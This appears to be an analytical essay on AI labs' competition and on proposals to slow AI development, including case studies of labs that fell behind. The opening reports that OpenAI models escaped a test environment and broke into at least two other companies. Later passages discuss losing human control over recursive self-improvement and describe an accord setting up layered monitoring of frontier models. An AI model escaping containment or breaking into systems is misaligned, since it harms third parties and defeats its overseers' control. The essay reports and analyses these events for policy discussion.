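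OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A week later, employees of the leading labs published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. An outside policy expert told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that many of the signatories wanted only the option of a pause.

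Shengjia Zhao, the lab's chief scientist, signed the open letter, as did Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research, and Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment and risk, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Most news reports name only Zhao, but The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also identifies Song. Meta had hired Zhao from OpenAI the previous summer, so the campaign brought in at least one senior person who disagreed with Zuckerberg about pace.

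The letter did not commit Meta to anything. Of the first 1,134 signatories, 62 worked at Meta, compared with 533 at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. People signed for different reasons. Danny Sawyer of Google, for example, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to reacting in a panic during a crisis.

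On the day the letter came out, Zuckerberg published an article in *The Wall Street Journal* making the opposite case. Semafor and Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) both name the *Journal*, and Meta referred reporters to the article there, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta's Zuckerberg Warns Against Curbs on Chinese AI Models*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* instead attributes his remarks that day to *The New York Times*. He may have spoken to the *Times* as well, since he also gave the *Financial Times* an interview that week.

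In the article, Zuckerberg argued that the defining question was who would have access to superintelligence. He said he was surprised that the discussion was "so filled with doom". He did not have to answer the letter's narrower point that governments should build the tools for slowing down before anyone knows whether they will need them.

The Next Web reported three objections to the letter. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the leaders who signed "could just stop". Others suspected the leading labs of trying to keep competitors out. Sinofsky's objection is weaker than it sounds, because a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still expect to achieve little by stopping alone, but it applies to leaders who take no smaller steps themselves.

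### Zuckerberg's argument against a coordinated slowdown

Zuckerberg wrote in the August essay that any lab that doesn't give its AI "a substantial amount of compute" for recursive self-improvement "will inherently fall behind". If such a system learned to get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of power, it could outweigh everyone else's AI while running on a small share of the world's chips. This resembles the argument by Anthropic and the letter's signatories that no company wants to hold back alone and that the result could be dangerous for everyone.

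Zuckerberg wanted several labs to reach self-improvement at about the same time, so that no single system would dominate, and he wanted people to direct most of the world's compute. Competing systems might restrain one another, as he hoped, but they could also compete in ways that harm people. He acknowledged that there was no clear reason to expect such systems to be benevolent. In the essay, he allowed for labs to "coordinate and adjust" if a self-improving AI showed signs of harmful behavior, but he warned that a policy delaying American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models get ahead.

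In September Amodei published a plan for companies and countries to coordinate a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. Zuckerberg replied on X on September 15 that every lab had the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace by itself. He argued that users would not trust an agent that ignored their wishes and that labs faced serious legal liability for harm. 凤凰网's *扎克伯格加入AI安全论战* (2026) reported that he agreed with Amodei about using independent evaluators, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already been working together on safety for several weeks without Meta.

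Zuckerberg, responding to a question from NBC News, rejected "some kind of industrywide coordination" and said each lab should take the time it needed when it saw problems, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). Customers and courts give companies a reason to fix defects that show up in their products, but they protect less well against a rare disaster. A company may not see the problem in time, and if the damage is large enough, no lawsuit could make it pay the full cost.

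### The White House accord

Three days after that report, on September 29, Zuckerberg signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. So did President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control that the companies should set up for frontier models:

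- The lab monitors a model's abilities and alignment during training and use.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no timetable. Trump called it "morally binding" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). It does not limit how fast a company may improve its models, though an auditor could find a danger that leads a lab to stop a training run.

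This probably suited Zuckerberg, because he wrote much of the accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation he had at a state dinner the week before. Five people familiar with the meeting later described him to Politico as the accord's chief architect (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*). Two of them said Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and government officials also helped shape the text. Microsoft and Amazon had people at the lunch but did not sign.

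The accord's terms closely match what Zuckerberg already favored. Meta had announced a role for its board in August, and he had praised outside evaluators two weeks before the signing. An accord without a speed limit may also have made one with a limit less likely, because the government could say it had already acted. But Amodei, who had been asking for more, also signed. Almost any verified slowdown would require monitoring during training and outside audits, so the accord could become a first step toward one. Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "a start".

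### Wang's warning

On Sunday, November 22, 2026, Wang wrote on X that "superintelligence is arriving". Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had just announced a proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. According to Lichtenberg, Wang concluded that AI models would clearly become intelligent enough to automate all AI research. He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or over AI 1,000 times more capable than people in every field.

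Wang also criticized the view within the industry that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only remaining problem is building it safely. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote, as quoted in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026). He wanted companies to depart "meaningfully" from the default path.

The warning alarmed people across American politics, and many asked what Meta would do about it. In a follow-up, Wang said Meta was investing more in safety every day. He cited the months-long delay of Muse and Zuckerberg's call for all labs, including Meta, to devote "the vast majority of compute" to customers rather than self-improvement. Neither shows that Meta had slowed its research, because the delay concerned a product and Zuckerberg's call had a large exception.

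In August Zuckerberg had written that labs needed enough compute to use some for self-improvement and "remain competitive", while committing "the significant majority" to people's own goals. How much compute Meta uses for self-improvement would therefore depend on how much its rivals use. Wang's word "unconstrained" also does not rule out self-improvement under some constraints.

Reserving most compute for customers is also a loose limit. In Gan's main example, labs that race at full speed use only half of their compute for capability research. If a lab doubled its total compute while cutting research's share from 50 to 30 percent, its research compute would still rise by 20 percent. Meta's capital spending nearly doubled in 2026, so this is a realistic concern. Zuckerberg's statement covers recursive self-improvement but does not clearly include ordinary training runs that human researchers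 direct.

### A change of mind, or a trailing lab's interest?

Wang's essay is the best evidence that somebody at the top of Meta had become more worried. It followed a striking demonstration of what AI could do and brought Meta a lot of hostile attention. Zhao's signature on the July letter is further evidence of worry. There is less evidence that Zuckerberg had become more worried. In April 2025 he doubted that progress would become explosively fast, and in the summer of 2026 he took AI self-improvement more seriously. But he still considered concentrated power the greater danger, and he told NBC News that he was "quite optimistic".

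The other explanation is that Meta favored limits that would restrain its competitors more than itself. Meta has billions of users, so serving them would take a large share of its compute anyway. A rule that most compute should go to customers would be harder on a lab with fewer users and a bigger research program. Other proposals in Zuckerberg's essay would also help a company in Meta's position. He defended distillation (training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one) and opposed leading labs keeping their best models to themselves. If the leaders had to release their models and everyone could train on the outputs, trailing labs could catch up more cheaply.

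The timing of Wang's warning also fits this explanation, because Meta's models had fallen further behind the leader since mid-October. But the Riemann proof came out the same weekend, which explains the timing more simply.

Meta's opposition to a coordinated slowdown is harder to interpret, because self-interest could explain either support or opposition, depending on which labs would have to slow down. A pause by only the leading labs would give Meta time to catch up, while a pause by every lab would keep it behind. Barmann (2026), in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, took the latter view, describing Zuckerberg's posts as an effort to stop anyone from interfering with Meta's attempt to catch up. The self-interest explanation needs more support than the fact that Meta's position was convenient.

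Meta's progress also made its position more important to everyone else. Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, argued in October that Meta had ended any hope of pacing the frontier by catching up, since a coordinated effort fails if one party refuses to join. That claim is too strong, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model a leader can safely wait while a weaker rival races, and the test comes when the rival draws level. But Meta had given the leading labs little reason to expect that it would hold back at that point.

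Leading labs have asked for limits too, not just companies that are behind. Anthropic proposed a verifiable pause when it was among the strongest labs in the world, and OpenAI helped shape the wording of the July letter. Their critics answer that a leading company benefits from keeping the labs in their current order. Almost any lab can therefore have a selfish reason to support some kind of limit, so public statements are poor evidence of any lab's sincerity.

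Decisions that require a company to give something up are better evidence of a slowdown. Altman said OpenAI had stopped training the model involved in its July security breach, a small but real reduction in capability work. Meta could provide comparable evidence by publishing how much compute it uses for capability research and then reducing that amount, not just its share of total compute. It could also accept a limit on its own training runs even if some rivals refused to join.

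## What other labs did when they fell behind

Google, Microsoft, xAI, Apple and OpenAI all trailed a competitor at some point between late 2022 and 2026. Google, Microsoft and xAI paid large sums for people who worked elsewhere, as Meta did. Apple licensed a competitor's model, and OpenAI mostly redirected its existing staff.

### Google after ChatGPT

Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and before ChatGPT most people in the field considered Google the leader in AI research. Google was working on a chatbot but had not released it. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, later said that the product "still had a lot of issues at that time" and that Google would probably have launched it "maybe a few months down the line" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*).

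If Pichai was right, Google was only months behind when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. It still declared a "code red", because Pichai feared for the future of its search engine. In April 2023 it merged its two main AI groups, Brain and DeepMind. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind. Demis Hassabis, who leads the combined group, told employees in a memo that they needed "to work with greater speed" (Google DeepMind, 2023). He also wrote that they should build AI "safely and responsibly", but the only oversight body he announced was a scientific board for research progress and direction.

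Google made its big bid for people more than a year later. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, had left in 2021 after Google refused to release a chatbot he had developed, and co-founded the startup Character.AI. In August 2024 Google licensed the startup's technology and hired him back. Google paid $2.7 billion, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*. The *Journal* also reported that Shazeer made hundreds of millions of dollars from the deal. His co-founder Daniel De Freitas and 30 of the startup's roughly 130 employees moved with him, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*.

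That works out at about $84 million for each of the 32 people. The figure is not comparable with a salary, because much of the money went to Character.AI's investors, who got $88 a share, roughly two and a half times the price in the last funding round. Still, a trailing lab was already paying very high prices for researchers a year before Meta's campaign.

Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who played a key role in bringing Shazeer back, said that Google had been too timid about releasing AI applications and now planned to launch them as soon as possible. Of all these cases, this is the clearest evidence that falling behind can make a company less careful. However, Google had been cautious about releases, not research, and it's unclear how much it was worried about harm rather than embarrassment. Its haste led to embarrassing failures, including historically inaccurate pictures from Gemini and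 search summaries that included advice to eat glue and rocks.

Google caught up in November 2025 with Gemini 3, three years after ChatGPT's release. Shazeer helped lead work on Gemini, but Google also had its own chips, a huge research staff and billions of users, so his share of the credit is as hard to establish as that of Meta's recruits. He left for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after Google paid to get him back (Axios, *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, 2026). In August, Axios wrote that one cost of this constant movement is that labs may end up paying repeatedly for the same small group of people.

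### Microsoft, and the startups that stopped building frontier models

Microsoft sold products built on OpenAI's models but had no comparable model of its own. In March 2024 it paid the startup Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a license, and hired most of its roughly 70 employees. One of them was Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder, who became head of Microsoft AI. That was at least $9 million a person, far less than Google paid for Character.AI's team. Suleyman later hired more than 20 researchers and engineers from Google, including Amar Subramanya, a vice president of engineering, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*.

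Microsoft did all this while it had the right to use some of the best models in the world. So a company with access to a good model still has reason to hire, at least when its only model supplier also competes with it for customers.

Until October 2025, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI also restricted it from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own. This limited a trailing company's research, but the two companies had agreed to it for commercial reasons. They lifted the restriction in a new agreement, and Microsoft announced its own superintelligence team within weeks, which suggests it had not come to prefer a slower pace.

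The startups in these deals behaved very differently from Google and Microsoft. Character.AI stopped developing its own models and switched to open ones, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. Inflection turned to selling AI services to businesses. Adept, which lost its chief executive and much of its team to Amazon in June 2024, said its original plan would have required a great deal of attention to raising money for its models.

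These startups behaved like the followers that drop out in the patent-race models. Labs that fall behind do not always escalate, and lack of money is a common reason to stop. But many of the startups' researchers moved to a richer company and went on building models there, so quitting slowed the field less than it otherwise would have. Shazeer, for example, went to work on Gemini at Google, where he had far more chips than at Character.AI.

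### xAI: from modest pay to a $60 billion purchase

Elon Musk's company xAI at first boasted of hiring people without matching Meta's offers. By the summer of 2025 it had hired between 14 and 18 engineers from Meta, according to Gulf News' *Elon Musk lures Zuckerberg’s AI stars, but not with cash*. Musk wrote that the engineers had come without "insane initial comp" (compensation), and that xAI's value could grow much more than Meta's.

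By March 2026 this approach was in trouble. Nine of Musk's 11 co-founders at xAI had left, along with about a dozen senior engineers, according to *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The company had reportedly paused Macrohard, a project to build an agent that could do any office job, after its leader left within weeks of taking over. Musk said he was rebuilding xAI "from the foundations up". He apologized to talented people the company had turned away and went back through their applications.

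Musk also admitted that xAI's Grok models trailed those of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in programming, and he aimed to close the gap by the middle of the year. The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"* linked this goal to the hiring of Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg from Cursor, a startup that makes a popular programming tool.

A month later, in April, Musk's rocket company SpaceX announced that it had the right to buy all of Cursor or to pay $10 billion to work with it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX Buys AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion Amid AI Race* (2026). SpaceX had bought xAI in February. Dina (2026), in *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*, reported that SpaceX signed the deal to buy Cursor in June, days after its own shares began trading, and would pay entirely in shares.

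The $60 billion price was about twice Cursor's valuation the previous November and almost eight times Quiroz-Gutierrez's figure for the entire 2025 market in coding tools. SpaceX got customers and a product as well as a team, so most of the price should not count as a bid for researchers. But the two companies also intended to build models together. Cursor (2026) announced in August that their partnership had begun as a way to speed up its model training and that it would now have "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world".

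The purchase had not enabled Musk to catch up with his competitors by the time he had hoped. On the day the deal closed, he told Cursor's employees that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors and that he wasn't used to losing, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. In August, it was too early to judge what Cursor's staff would contribute.

### Apple and Gemini

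Apple had as much reason as Meta to be unhappy with its models in 2025. Customers had responded poorly to Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, and the company kept delaying improvements to its assistant, Siri. Apple considered using models from OpenAI or Anthropic for Siri while its own team continued developing an alternative.

Gurman (2025) reports in *Apple loses its top AI models executive to Meta’s hiring spree* that the talk of outside models damaged morale in that team of roughly 100 people. Ruoming Pang, who led the team, left for Meta in July, and several of his engineers told colleagues that they planned to leave too. A company that considers licensing a model therefore risks losing researchers, because those who want to build one of the best models have little reason to stay if the company may buy one instead.

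The Information described another source of frustration. Pang's team wanted to release some of its models openly, which would have let outside researchers help improve them. Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, refused. He worried that people would see how much worse the models became when Apple shrank them to fit on an iPhone.

Apple had let Pang go without a counteroffer, but by December its chief executive, Tim Cook, was trying to prevent further departures with better pay, according to Fortune (2025). In January 2026 at least four more AI researchers and a senior Siri executive left, as MacDailyNews' *Latest blow to Apple* (2026) relayed from Bloomberg. Apple recruited a new head of AI, Subramanya, from Microsoft, which had hired him from Google months before. But it did not try to assemble a team of stars as Meta had.

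On January 12, Apple and Google announced that Apple would base its next models on Gemini. In the joint statement (Google, 2026), Apple called Google's technology "the most capable foundation" for its models. Apple did not disclose the price, but earlier reports had put it at around $1 billion a year, according to The Express Tribune's *Apple partners with Google to power AI Siri using Gemini models*. That amount would pay about 13 researchers at Meta's reported top rate of $75 million a year, and it equals 1.4 percent of Meta's capital spending in 2025.

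Apple used the license to improve its own models. The family it introduced in June 2026 consists of custom models distilled from Gemini, according to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*. Distillation let Apple benefit from some of the work of Google's researchers without hiring any of them. Apple probably learned less about how to build the next model, though, and distillation left it dependent on Google. Apple runs the most powerful of the new models on Nvidia chips in Google's data centers.

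Of the large companies that fell behind, Apple came closest to accepting its position, but it kept developing models and may not accept that position for long. In November 2026 John Ternus, Cook's successor, reportedly pressed Federighi in a private meeting for a more ambitious AI plan. Levytam (2026), in *Ternus Reportedly Urges Federighi to Accelerate Apple's AI Plans*, added that Mike Rockwell, who runs Siri engineering, was considering his future.

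### OpenAI's own code red

On December 1, 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. He called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other work, including advertising and autonomous agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025).

OpenAI was only slightly behind Google. Altman wrote in the same memo that OpenAI would release a reasoning model the following week that beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal tests, and GPT-5.2 came out on December 11. OpenAI must have been training that model well before the code red, so the quick release is weak evidence of what the code red achieved. ChatGPT still had far more users, with 800 million a week compared with Gemini's 650 million a month.

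OpenAI gave up revenue to move faster. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the projects Altman postponed were supposed to help the company break even by 2030. He delayed agents, which could count as slowing one line of capability work, to free people for another.

Goldman said OpenAI "cannot afford to slow down" because it was losing money and counting on raising another $100 billion, which investors would be less willing to provide if ChatGPT lost ground. Google and Meta could cover a bad year with advertising profits, but OpenAI depended on investors and so had less freedom to fall behind, even if its leaders thought a slower pace was right.

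OpenAI recovered without a hiring campaign, although in January it rehired Luke Metz, Barret Zoph and a third former employee from Thinking Machines. By October 2026 its best model was well ahead of Google's.

### Which companies bid for people

| Company | How far behind | First response | Bid for outsiders | Capability research | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, from late 2022 | Months, by Pichai's account | Alarm, then a merger of its AI groups | $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI | Sped up | Passed OpenAI in November 2025 |
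| Microsoft, 2024 | No frontier model of its own | Hired most of Inflection's staff | $650 million, then 20 or more people from Google | Restricted by contract until October 2025 | Started a superintelligence team |
| Meta, 2025 | 15th of 101 models | Hired from rivals | $14.3 billion for its Scale AI stake, plus large pay packages | Sped up | Joint second in October 2026, then fell back |
| Apple, 2025 | Considered rivals' models for Siri | Looked for a license | Little | Continued, using Gemini | Improved its models but lost researchers |
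| OpenAI, December 2025 | Weeks | Moved staff to ChatGPT | A few former colleagues | Refocused on ChatGPT | Passed Google by October 2026 |
| xAI, 2026 | Behind three labs in programming | Rebuilt the company | $60 billion in shares for Cursor | Sped up | Still behind in August 2026 |

Meta's decision to buy talent was fairly typical of a rich company that wanted its own frontier model, but its offers to individuals were unusually large. Google and Microsoft each made one large deal for an existing team, while Meta made separate offers to dozens of people at several companies.

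Only companies with enough cash or valuable enough shares could bid for researchers, and not all of them did. Apple could have afforded a campaign like Meta's but chose not to run one. SpaceX bought Cursor without using cash because its newly listed shares were valuable enough. Character.AI, Inflection and Adept had neither the cash nor the shares to compete, and richer companies bid for their staff.

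A threat to its main business explains Google's reaction well, since people who ask a chatbot a question may not search for the answer. The lack of such a threat helps explain Apple's calm, since Apple mostly sells devices and its customers can use ChatGPT or Gemini on an iPhone. But this explanation fits Meta poorly, because Meta's advertising revenue was growing when it bid more for individual researchers than anyone else had. Zuckerberg's belief that superintelligence might be two or three years away explains those bids better than any immediate danger to Facebook or Instagram.

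Founders were behind the three most expensive deals. Zuckerberg controls Meta's votes, Musk runs SpaceX, and Brin and his co-founder Larry Page hold a majority of the votes at Google's parent company. A founder with that much power can approve a strange-looking price in a few days without fear of being fired if the deal turns out badly. Apple and Microsoft, which are run by professional managers, spent less. Microsoft still bid, so having a controlling founder seems to affect the size of a bid more than the decision to make one.

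The chance to license a good model probably mattered most for Apple. Google already paid Apple to be the iPhone's default search engine, and Apple was not trying to sell AI models to other businesses, so Google risked little by helping it. Meta would have been a more awkward customer because it competes with Google for advertising. For xAI or OpenAI, licensing a rival's model would have meant giving up the main thing they sell.

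These explanations are plausible, but six companies are too few to confirm them. Four yes-or-no factors can combine in 16 ways, so most combinations have no example. The cases also affected one another, since Google's recovery caused OpenAI's alarm and Meta's campaign made Apple's problems worse.

### Looking for a trailing lab that slowed down

In the coverage of these six companies, no trailing lab chose to do less capability research for the sake of safety. Character.AI, Inflection and Adept did less because they lacked money or had lost their leading researchers. Microsoft worked under a contractual limit and moved quickly once that limit ended. Google had been cautious about releasing its chatbot while it was still ahead, and its leaders regretted that caution.

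This comparison covers only six famous American companies, however, and they are famous partly because they responded so visibly. Journalists write about code-red memos and billion-dollar deals, but a lab that trains smaller models, moves into a specialty or lets a project lapse may get no coverage. If there are many such labs, the well-known cases make escalation look more common than it is.

This comparison also leaves out Chinese labs. Several trailed the American leaders throughout this period and kept releasing better models, but a shortage of advanced chips limited what they could do. If one of them trained fewer large models, it would be hard to tell whether it did so by choice.

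A fairer test would start with every company that had trained a large language model by the end of 2023, perhaps using Epoch AI's database, and follow them all for three years. Researchers could record whether each company trained larger models, hired from rivals, licensed a model, specialized or quit. They would have to ask the companies for their reasons, because outsiders can't tell whether a company cut its research budget out of caution or because it ran out of money.
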